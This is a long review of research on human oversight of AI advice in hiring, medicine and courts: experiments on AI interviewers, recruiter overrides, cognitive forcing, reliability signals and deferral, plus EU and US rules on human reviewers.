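An employer could give its staff a tool that measures bias instead of expecting them to notice it. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested a dashboard called FairAware with 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard showed four fairness measures for software that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The data were invented and had biases built in. One measure was the ratio of selection rates used in the example of 200 applicants.

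Participants chose a characteristic, such as age or gender, and named the group that the software disadvantaged most. Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "women". HR employees did no better than job seekers, and years of HR experience made no difference, although the groups of 35 were too small to rule out a moderate advantage for HR employees. People who spent longer on the task did better.

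Many of those who found the right group did not understand the measures. The median score on a test of understanding rose only from 40% before using the dashboard to 43% afterwards. People's confidence in their understanding depended more on prior familiarity with fairness measures than on their test scores. The task was also easier than noticing bias on the job, because the dashboard had already calculated the scores for each group. Recruiters who can identify the worst score may still not know whether it justifies changing the software.

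These measures are easy to confuse. Verheyden and colleagues define the selection ratio so that a low value indicates discrimination, but later write that a high value means the algorithm is unfair.

### When human review corrected the bias

Reviewers do not simply copy the AI. In the three occupations where Peng's neural network had significant gender gaps, workers who used it showed smaller gaps than the network itself, and the professionals in Gaudeul's study often overrode their AI. But overrides remove bias only if they fall mainly on the biased recommendations, and reviewers seldom know which those are.

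Noticing the bias seems to help. In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), *Michael is better than Mehmet*, 260 people saw an algorithm's preselection of German and Turkish candidates, and about 60% of those who saw a biased version did not notice the bias. According to Wilson and colleagues, those who noticed it relied on the algorithm less. But they may already have been more attentive or more opposed to discrimination, and Gaudeul's participants were influenced by a bias even though the researchers had pointed it out to them. Explaining the AI's advice is not a reliable remedy either. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports that explanations failed to offset the harm from wrong recommendations in a personnel selection task.

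Reviewers can also reject advice that would have helped minority candidates. In a German experiment, *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias*, participants were less likely to choose a candidate they saw as foreign if the AI had recommended that person. The researchers attribute this to distrust of algorithms. Correcting bias in hiring software therefore may not make recruiters' choices fairer.

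*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports the clearest success, from real vacancies at a Danish job portal. Recruiters there contacted a more balanced mix of men and women than the AI had recommended. They could also search the whole database of more than 180,000 CVs, with names and photos hidden, and the candidates they found that way were more balanced by gender than those they accepted from the AI. But the recruiters chose when to consult the AI, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the rest.

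## Job screening: field trials with real applicants

An employer might want hiring software to select a balanced mix of candidates, but also people who pass the final interview, stay in the job or do it well. A system that is best on one of these measures can be worst on another.

### What counts as a good result

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for the same kind of job, half of them women, and three systems each shortlist 40.

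| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the final interview and were hired | 24 | 20 | 18 |
| Still employed after a year | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| Strong performers, according to their managers | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Women on the shortlist | 12 | 20 | 16 |

System A might favour people who talk well, while System B might favour people with few other job offers, who therefore stay. System C finds the best workers, some of whom soon leave for better jobs. Each seller could truthfully advertise its system as the best of the three by choosing a different measure.

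Job offers are an especially weak measure, because recruiters can make more of them by lowering their standards. Passing an interview reflects one more person's opinion. Staying in a job is an objective measure, but it depends on the pay and the manager as well as on the choice of applicant. Job performance is closest to what most employers want, but measuring it takes months and is possible only for people who were hired.

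Fairness also depends on how finely researchers divide the applicants. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes Galdón-Clavell's audit of a public employment service, which covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies. Overall selection rates were equal, but there were differences by age and salary.

### AI interview reports for recruiters

In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (first titled *Better Together*), Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) measured the pass rate in a final interview. They worked with micro1, a recruitment platform whose AI interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, asks follow-up questions and sets a short coding task. The recruiter then gets a report that rates each required skill from "not familiar" to "senior".

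In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers then randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw the report or to one who did not. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiter had chosen whom interviewed everyone on the shortlists. The manager passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a rough 95% confidence interval of 1 to 34 points.

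The second experiment covered 34,493 applicants for one junior job, only some of whom were invited to the AI interview. Each group produced 35 finalists, of whom 19 passed in the AI group and 12 in the other. Chance could explain this gap of 20 percentage points (rough interval −3 to 43). The AI group also had almost three times as many applicants to choose from, and a simulation by Aka and colleagues suggests that this could account for up to 4.5 points of the gap.

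Recruiters in both groups saw an automated score for each résumé, so the experiments did not compare AI with no AI. Recruiters without the interview report seem to have relied heavily on that score, since their finalists in the first experiment averaged 92 out of 100. The experiments also had no AI-alone arm, so they do not show whether a shortlist of the applicants with the best AI ratings would have done as well as the recruiters' choices, or better.

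Still, there is good reason to expect these reports to help, because an interview produces facts that are not in the résumé. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment, by contrast, received a second reading of an X-ray they had already seen. In the second experiment, the AI rated about 21% of the people who completed the interview "not familiar" with a required skill they had listed. An independent developer who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with the AI on 96% of the skills.

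The pass rate doesn't measure the interview's burden on applicants. Three quarters of those invited never completed it, and the roughly 6,400 who did spent about 4,170 hours on it. The researchers estimate that this saved recruiters 78 hours, or one hour for every 53 that applicants spent. Five months later, 16% of those who dropped out reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 22% of those who finished. This is evidence against the idea that the interview mainly drove away people whom other employers wanted. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with micro1.

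### A voice AI as the interviewer

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, followed applicants further, into their first month of work. Their AI telephoned applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines and asked the questions a recruiter would have asked, but gave no recommendation. A human recruiter then reviewed the recording, the transcript and a standardised test, and decided whether to make an offer.

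The researchers randomly assigned 67,056 applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The last row of the table follows from their counts.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Share of those who started who stayed a month | 82% | 82% |

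Applicants in the AI group were 17% more likely to be in the job after a month, entirely because more of them received offers and started work. People who started stayed equally often in both groups. The paper also reports a 6% advantage in retention among everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes that figure as covering only people who accepted an offer and started work.

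The result is still good for an employer that needs staff. If recruiters had made more offers only by lowering their standards, more new employees should have failed to start or left early. In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in new employees' productivity.

The AI may have helped by being more thorough. Its median interview covered nine topics, compared with five for human recruiters. The recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant did not seem to meet a requirement, while the AI ended about 7% of its interviews early for this reason.

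The AI may not account for the whole gain, because recruiters in the human group judged interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group reviewed interviews they had not conducted. A recruiter who has just spent 15 minutes on a dull call may judge the applicant more harshly than one who reads the transcript later. A further group, in which recruiters judged their colleagues' interviews, would show how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from separating interviewing from judging.

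The gains already reflect the AI's failures. About 5% of applicants in the AI group refused to continue with it, and technical faults disrupted another 7% of interviews. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human-led ones, which would offset some of the time saved.

When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who chose a person. An employer that offers the choice therefore can't find out which interviewer works better by comparing the two groups.

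These were short, structured interviews for jobs with very high turnover, and Jabarian says voice AI currently suits such jobs best. After the study ended, he took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm that had supplied the data.

### Recorded interviews scored by people and by AI

Some employers ask applicants to record their answers with no interviewer present. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested how many applicants would agree to this. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to a recorded interview, a live video call or no interview. People in the last group only had to click a link to confirm they were still interested.

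| Share who completed the step | No interview | Live video call | Recorded interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 85% | 68% | 40% |
| Applicants with the top quarter of résumé scores | 89% | 70% | 40% |

Recorded interviews deterred strong applicants about as often as others. Men were five percentage points more likely than women to complete one, but men and women were equally likely to confirm their interest when there was no interview. Telling applicants that an AI, instead of a person, would judge the recording lowered completion by three points, a difference that could be due to chance. Applicants seem to have objected mainly to the recording itself. In a separate survey experiment, people thought recorded interviews were less fair than live ones and expected to face more competition in them.

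A trial that started with completed interviews would have missed all of this. It would also have made the format look better for women than it was, because its data would have excluded the women who dropped out.

Avery and colleagues then had an AI and professional recruiters score 1,019 completed interviews. The AI used only the transcripts. No recruiter saw its scores, so this part of the study compares recruiters alone with the AI alone.

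| | Everyone scored | Recruiters' top quarter | AI's top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 63% | 48% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32% | 30% | 37% |

Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI may produce more diverse shortlists, but diversity and equal selection rates are different aims. The recruiters put women in their top quarter at 84% of the rate for men, which just satisfies the American four-fifths rule. The AI put men in its top quarter at only about 65% of the rate for women, which falls short of the rule. If the women gave better answers, the AI's list may be more accurate, but selection rates don't measure the quality of the answers.

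To find out whose scores were more accurate, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. A rise of one standard deviation in the AI's score was associated with a seven percentage point higher chance of having a new job or role, compared with four points for the recruiters' score. When the researchers used both scores together, the recruiters' score added almost nothing to the prediction.

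This is weaker support for the AI than it sounds. Its score explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role, and when the analysis included both the AI's and the recruiters' scores, the AI's lead on this outcome was not quite statistically significant. Finding a new job also doesn't show that someone does it well. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform. If some applicants later applied to employers that used the same scoring software, a high score could have helped them get the job, so the AI would partly have been predicting the effects of its own scoring.

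The recruiters may have done worse because they formed an opinion too early. Their scores for later answers had correlations above 0.80 with their score for the first, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. An employer could test this cheaply by having a different recruiter score each of an applicant's answers.

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci had earlier tested the effect of showing evaluators an AI's scores. Evaluators rated women lower than men when they did not see the scores, and the gap closed when they did. This gives some reason to show recruiters the scores for the sake of fairness, but it does not show that the ratings became more accurate.

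### When recruiters choose whether to look

In the Danish study, Kaya and Bogers compared all three ways of deciding across 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters contacted a more balanced mix of men and women than the AI had recommended. Kaya and Bogers divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so a result of 1 means equal chances.

| | Women's chance relative to men's |
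|---|---|
| AI's top suggestions, all vacancies | 0.70 |
| People contacted when the recruiter skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| People contacted when the recruiter looked at the list | 0.85 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together are "more than the sum of its parts". But recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the list, based partly on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill.

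That choice alone could produce a gap like the one between the last two rows. Suppose looking at the list has no effect, and recruiters contact women at 0.95 times the men's rate for office jobs and 0.60 times for building jobs, where fewer women have the right experience. If office jobs make up 70% of the vacancies where recruiters look at the list and 50% of those where they don't, the average ratios are about 0.85 and 0.78. The list would seem to make recruiters fairer only because they look at it more often for office jobs.

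The published figures suggest that something like this happened. The AI's own top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 for vacancies where recruiters looked at the list, which implies about 0.68 for the others. No recruiter had yet influenced those suggestions, so the vacancies themselves must have differed. That difference of 0.03 is most of the 0.04 gap in the table. (The article's text gives the gap as 0.063, which does not match its own averages.)

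In vacancies where recruiters looked at the list, the people they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the AI's top suggestions. This is better evidence that recruiters corrected some of the AI's imbalance, because recruiters' choice of when to look does not affect comparisons within the same vacancies. The company could test whether the list also improves recruiters' own searches by hiding it for a random half of vacancies.

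The portal records which candidates replied with interest, but not whom employers eventually hired. More balanced lists did not get fewer interested replies. A reply shows only that the candidate liked the job, so this is mildly reassuring for an employer worried that balance lowers quality.

### Managers who overrule a test

The best-known evidence on overrides in hiring predates today's AI. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could still hire whom they liked. A manager overruled the test by, for example, hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available.

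Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires than managers who had similar applicants to choose from but overruled it less often. Aka and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that managers who overrode the score hired people who stayed for less time than those the algorithm would have selected. Some managers may have known something relevant that the test did not measure, such as that a yellow applicant lived next door to the workplace or had impressed everyone in the interview. But if such knowledge explained most overrides, the managers who overruled the test more often should have made hires at least as good as the other managers did.

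Length of stay might also be the wrong measure if managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity. Hoffman and colleagues checked jobs where firms recorded output and found no sign of this.

The finding is about averages, so it does not show that every override was wrong. Some managers may use their discretion well, as some of the judges in Angelova's study did. The finding also comes from jobs where a test can measure much of what matters. A manager hiring a research director has more to learn from a conversation, and has too few past hires to check her judgement against. For high-volume jobs, though, an employer should ask managers to record why they overruled a score, and later compare how those hires did with other hires.

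### Shared software, gaming and past hiring

A flaw in widely used software can lead many employers to reject the same person, whereas a prejudiced recruiter affects only one employer's applicants. Suppose that each of ten employers rejects 30% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, all ten would reject only about six suitable people in a million. If they all use the same score and cut-off, all ten would reject the same 30%. Employers differ in their jobs and cut-offs, so the real figure should lie somewhere in between, but no employer could discover it from its own records.

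*Mobley v. Workday* is a test of who is legally responsible for such errors. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. He alleged that its screening tools had led employers to reject him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, the court ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. On 16 May 2025, it gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim in a nationwide collective action. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and the court did not decide in either ruling whether they do.

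Applicants can also learn to game the software, for example by reading out answers written by another AI during an online interview. Jabarian and Henkel list scripted answers and parroted buzzwords among the problems a voice agent must handle, and micro1 gives each interview a proctoring score. Field trials usually test applicants who have never used the system before. Once coaching websites have worked out which answers score well, the scores may predict job performance less accurately, so an employer should keep checking them against the performance of recent hires.

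Finally, software can treat past hiring decisions as the standard for success. Kaya and Bogers suspect that their recommender learned some of its bias from a period when recruiters still saw candidates' names and photographs. The interview-scoring AI that Avery and colleagues studied was trained on expert ratings of more than 125,000 interviews, so it judged answers by what earlier evaluators had liked.

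Software that learns from people does not always repeat their mistakes. Aka and colleagues cite a study by Cowgill in which a machine-learning résumé screener selected better candidates than human reviewers did, and gave more interviews to people with unusual backgrounds. To keep improving such software, an employer will have to interview some people the software rates poorly, because otherwise the employer will never find out if those ratings were wrong.

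## Choosing safeguards: when to show advice, what to show with it and when to defer

An organisation that introduces AI advice has to decide when to show it to staff and what to show with it. It can also leave out the recommendation, or let the AI decide some cases alone. Most of these choices reduce one kind of error but increase another, so the organisation first needs to know whether its staff err mainly by following wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice.

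### Asking for the person's own judgement first

A recruiter who must enter her own score before she sees the AI's has to read the application. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing, because they interrupt the habit of agreeing with the AI. Other versions make people wait for the advice or ask for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested all three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced overreliance. According to *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), that study and later ones also found that people who decide first may accept less advice, whether it is right or wrong, and consider such systems less useful.

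Mastrianni's own experiment suggests the drawback can be large for experts. Thirty-five clinicians with trauma training listened to spoken reports on 12 simulated emergencies based on real injured children. They had about two minutes per case to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In half the cases, a simulated AI showed recommendations at the end of the report, and a quarter of these were wrong. The clinicians usually answered early, although they didn't have to.

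When clinicians had answered wrongly and then saw a right recommendation, they switched to it only 15 times out of 66. When they had answered correctly and then saw a wrong recommendation, they abandoned their answer 2 times out of 31. The narrow formulas put this at 77% underreliance and 6% overreliance. No group saw the recommendation first, so some of this resistance may have come from the clinicians' expertise or the time limit rather than from answering first.

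Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar reluctance among 27 people solving visual puzzles. Their accuracy rose only from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answers, although the screen showed that the AI was right about 76% of the time. The odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer fell by 42% for each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale.

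Asking staff for their own answer before showing the AI's advice therefore suits workplaces where people are good at the task but follow wrong advice too often. It is a poor choice where the AI is much more accurate than they are. A manager can tell it is failing if staff almost never change their first answers, or if they enter a placeholder just to see the advice, as when a recruiter gives every applicant three out of five.

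A milder measure is to make people wait after they see the advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, a compulsory ten-second wait reduced overreliance among laypeople who were answering science questions and had reported high trust in the AI. For people with low trust, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" before it answered had little effect. But even short delays matter in an emergency. Mastrianni's group cites an experiment with laypeople under time pressure in which showing advice first led to faster answers of similar accuracy.

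### Giving information without a recommendation

If people follow recommendations too readily, a system could organise the facts and let people draw their own conclusions. Mastrianni's clinicians saw a display in three of their 12 cases that listed injuries and abnormal vital signs as the report mentioned them. In six others, the same display ended with a risk level and a recommendation. Clinicians had no AI in the remaining three cases, where about 56% of their decisions were right.

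The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and a recommendation as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, which could be chance (0.79 to 1.98). The analysis left out one clinician whose videos had not played properly. Information alone may still help, because the clinicians saw few cases with it and the difference between the two displays was not statistically significant.

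The recommendations may not have caused most of the improvement, much of which could be due to chance or differences between the cases. Clinicians settled most of their answers before any recommendation could appear. These early answers were right 64% of the time in the cases that ended with a recommendation and 55% of the time in the cases with information alone, although the displays had worked the same way up to that point. The 64% leaves out wrong answers that clinicians corrected after seeing the recommendation, but there were too few of those to explain the gap. Whether the recommendation was right also had no detectable effect on accuracy.

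Showing an AI's explanation without its recommendation may help people keep their skills. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment on nutrition decisions in which people learned from an AI's explanations when they saw no recommendation, but learned nothing when they saw a recommendation after making their own decision. This could matter to a hospital worried about a decline in skill like the one Budzyń's group reported in colonoscopy.

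An information display can still mislead. One surgical resident in the trauma experiment warned that it could emphasise the wrong finding or play down whatever it left out. Such mistakes are harder to audit than a wrong recommendation because the display gives no answer to score. A hospital should check whether its doctors are more likely to make errors when the display omits something important.

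### Showing counter-arguments when trust is high

A counter-argument is a short statement of why the AI's answer might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* tested whether it helps to show one only to people likely to accept the answer without much thought. After each of 30 cases, participants learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was above 8, the next recommendation came with one or two reasons to doubt it. In a separate test, people whose rating was below 5 saw reasons in the AI's favour.

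The trust ratings predicted behaviour. When doctors disagreed with an incorrect AI diagnosis, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When they disagreed with a correct one, they rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% if it was higher. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that trust questionnaires predict reliance poorly, because those questionnaires compared different people's general opinions, while these ratings tracked each doctor's trust from case to case.

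Showing counter-arguments when people's trust was high reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task, and improved final decisions. Showing them every time helped less, and when the AI was overconfident, doing so left people worse off than showing none. The researchers also tested both kinds of argument with a real language model and laypeople. Overreliance at high trust was 42% with the arguments and 56% without them, and underreliance at low trust was 44% with them and 65% without.

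These comparisons are limited because the groups were small and the arguments can change who is included. The comparisons cover only moments when trust was high or low. A doctor who reads a good counter-argument may lower her trust rating to 7, which removes her later cases from the high-trust comparison.

In the main experiments, the researchers had a language model write reasons to doubt each possible answer, including the right one. The doctor therefore couldn't infer that the AI was wrong just because there was a counter-argument. The counter-argument could help only by making the doctor think again, or by being noticeably weaker when the AI was right. If staff start rejecting right and wrong advice equally often, the arguments are just making them distrust the AI.

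The method also needs a trust rating after every case. The researchers tried to infer trust from earlier cases instead, but none of their methods detected high or low trust with an F1 score above 0.5 (1 is perfect). A busy radiologist would soon tire of giving ratings, and could avoid the counter-arguments by always answering 7. A judge would have a more basic problem, because she rarely learns the outcomes she would need to decide how far to trust the AI.

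### Reporting how the AI did on similar cases

A local reliability signal shows how often the AI has been right on past cases similar to the current one. A doctor cannot judge from an overall accuracy of 80% whether the AI is reliable for a particular patient. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) produced such a signal by training a second, simpler model on the first model's mistakes. The second model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and the screen showed how often the first model had been right about the person's group.

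The 272 participants were American laypeople. After ten practice cases, each read 40 profiles listing details such as age, education and working hours, and guessed whether each person earned more than $80,000. They learned the right answer each time. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
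| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and the gain was less than two extra right answers out of 40. Both averages are slightly above the AI's 80%, so this may be a rare case of complementary performance.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article for doctors by several of the same researchers, says the record on similar cases was what helped, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support that emphasis, because ordinary confidence scores did at least as well. When the AI was wrong and the signal was reassuring, participants shown either signal followed the AI more often than those shown only its prediction. The experiment is also weak evidence about doctors, since nobody in it made a medical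 decision.

When the AI's prediction was wrong, both signals helped if they were low and did harm if they were high. Behzad's group chose the cases so that the signals were low for four of the AI's eight errors and high for the other four. In real use, the signals could be high for a larger share of errors, because the second model was only 66% accurate at telling the first model's mistakes from its correct answers, compared with 50% for guessing.

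A hospital can build such a signal only if it knows the outcomes of its past cases. A court or an employer would have outcomes mainly for the people it released or hired. Each should keep comparing the displayed rates with later results. If the screen shows 95% accuracy for a group of patients but the AI is right about only 80% of the next hundred, the signal is encouraging overreliance.

### Matching the explanation to the task

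Cohen and colleagues tested the same kinds of support on two tasks. In one, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was correct about 60% of the time.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
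| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanation made people better at both accepting its right answers and correcting its wrong ones, which few safeguards achieve. People who saw the explanation were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. But no group answered without AI, so the experiment cannot show complementary performance.

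That advantage depends on the AI being wrong so often. If people kept accepting 89.2% of its right answers and correcting 47.5% of its wrong ones, they would be more accurate than the AI alone only when it was right less than about 81% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would be right about 87% of the time, eight points less than the AI alone.

The explanations did not help on visual puzzles, where 100 people had to work out the missing panel in a pattern. Accuracy was 25% without AI and between 54% and 61% with it, and nothing shown alongside the AI's answer made a significant difference. People who read the AI's explanation corrected 16% of its wrong answers, while those who saw probabilities corrected 38%, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. In the smaller puzzle study, explanations made people more confident but not more accurate.

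A likely reason is that readers can check a written argument against a written question one step at a time. A fluent description of a pattern is harder to check because they still have to see whether the pattern is there. But the logic experiment also used a newer language model, so better explanations could account for some of the difference. In stroke rehabilitation, counterfactual explanations seemed to make laypeople more selective but therapists only more distrustful, which is another reason for caution about applying results from one task to another.

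Systems should therefore show an explanation only if it has helped people in a test on the actual decision. The clearest sign that an explanation has failed is that people become more confident but no more accurate.

### Deferring uncertain cases

The measures so far all leave a person to weigh the AI's answer. With deferral, the AI decides some cases itself and passes the uncertain ones to a person. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) calculates total errors as the AI's errors on the cases it keeps plus the person's errors on the rest, so each case should go to whichever is less likely to get it wrong.

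The designer therefore needs to know both how uncertain the AI is about a case and how well a person would judge the same case. If an AI is unsure about a blurred scan but a doctor would do even worse, passing the scan to the doctor adds work and errors.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans. The AI and the doctor are each wrong on 100 of them, but on different kinds of scan.

| AI's confidence | Scans | AI wrong | Doctor wrong, reading without AI |
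|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 14 (2%) | 35 (5%) |
| Medium | 200 | 36 (18%) | 30 (15%) |
| Low | 100 | 50 (50%) | 35 (35%) |

The hospital can choose how many scans to pass to the doctor:

| Scans passed to the doctor | Doctor's readings | AI errors that nobody reviews | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Low confidence | 100 | 50 | 85 |
| Low and medium confidence | 300 | 14 | 79 |
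| All | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

Sending the doctor only the low- and medium-confidence scans gives the fewest errors and saves 70% of the doctor's readings. But going from 100 to 300 readings prevents only six more errors, so a hospital short of doctors might reasonably have them read only 100. The hospital also needs to know whether the 14 unreviewed errors are missed cancers or false alarms. If they are all missed cancers, and most of the doctor's errors are false alarms, the plan with the fewest errors may not be the safest.

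Deferral is most dangerous when the AI becomes wrong with high confidence. If a new scanner raised the AI's error rate on the 700 high-confidence scans from 2% to 8%, its errors on them would rise from 14 to 56, and total errors would rise from 79 to 121. The doctor would not notice the change because she would never see those scans. The hospital should therefore have someone check a random 100 of them. With good follow-up, the check would find about two errors at the old error rate and about eight at the new one.

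Cohen and colleagues calculated what a deferral rule would have achieved on the visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its most likely option was sufficiently more probable than the second, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when the same people saw the AI's probabilities and decided every case themselves. The rule would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors than the participants did, but accuracy would have been higher because the rule would have stopped them from rejecting the AI's correct answers. Nobody has tested the rule on new people, so the gain may be smaller in use.

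The Swedish mammography trial applied the same idea more cautiously, with one radiologist still reading every examination that the AI rated lower-risk. Mozannar's group gives further reasons for caution. The law may forbid a machine to make the final decision, people may have information the AI lacks, and the best division of work can change, for instance when a ward is unusually full. Courts also face the problem behind triage scores, because even a confident prediction of rearrest does not show whether bail would prevent it.

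Mozannar and colleagues propose teaching people when to leave a case to the AI. Trainees solve a few carefully chosen cases, see how they and the AI did, and write down a rule for when to trust it. In a test with crowdworkers answering questions about written passages, about half correctly worked out where the AI tended to fail, and those people did better afterward. The other half did not work this out despite the same training, so a hospital should test what its staff have learned before relying on it.

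### What the law requires of the reviewer

The EU AI Act covers all four fields in different ways. The European Commission lists software that sorts CVs among its examples of high-risk AI. Annex III of the Act also classes as high-risk the tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, and tools that help judges apply the law to the facts of a case. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI predictions, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. Medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess.

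The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk systems:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Hiring, law enforcement and court systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
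| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private employer that buys screening software in 2026 could therefore use it for years without having these duties, as long as nobody significantly redesigns it.

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to make overseers aware of automation bias and to enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 amendment, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, left both articles unchanged but softened the general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

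The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit some duties for medical devices, including those in Article 14, where other EU law already gives equal protection. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027. Technical standards could define the duty of oversight more precisely, but the European Parliament reports that only one standard for high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management.

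In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 determines which clinical software the Food and Drug Administration can regulate as a medical device. Software that makes recommendations to doctors can be exempt if the doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption, so an AI that reads mammograms is a device, while one that suggests diagnoses from a patient's written record may not be. For exempt software, the doctor's ability to check the advice partly replaces a regulator's check.

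American discrimination law applies to hiring whether a person or a program selects the applicants. Some places have added rules for software. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell people when they use it. A New York City law, enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of how often a tool selects people of each sex and race. That law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or is used to overrule a human conclusion, so an employer may avoid the audit by describing the score as one factor among several. But in Wilson's experiment, even people who called the AI's advice unimportant changed their choices substantially when it was biased.

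### Whether reviewers can do what the law asks

Article 14 treats awareness of automation bias as a protection, but the experiments give little reason to think that awareness alone helps much. A biased AI influenced the hiring professionals in Gaudeul's experiment despite a warning. The Cures Act relies on doctors being able to review the reasons for a recommendation, but even in the best condition of Cohen's logic experiment, people who could see the AI's reasons left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

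The trauma clinicians show that experts can resist wrong advice when they have already formed their own judgement. Neither law requires reviewers to form one before seeing the advice, or sets a minimum time for doing so. Reviewers may also be too afraid to use their authority to overrule the AI. Several of the clinicians feared that ignoring a recommendation could have legal consequences, and a surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI than a senior doctor would be.

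As with the emergency diagnoses, reviewing a very accurate AI can add more errors than it removes. If the doctor in the deferral example also reviewed the 700 high-confidence scans and corrected seven of the AI's 14 errors, she would end up with the same number of errors if she overruled the AI on just seven of the 686 scans it got right.

Accountability can still justify a right of appeal and a named responsible person, even when reviewing every case would make decisions less accurate. If the purpose of review is to catch errors, regulators could ask each organisation how many wrong outputs its reviewers correct and how many right ones they overrule. Neither Article 14 nor the Cures Act requires anyone to measure either number.
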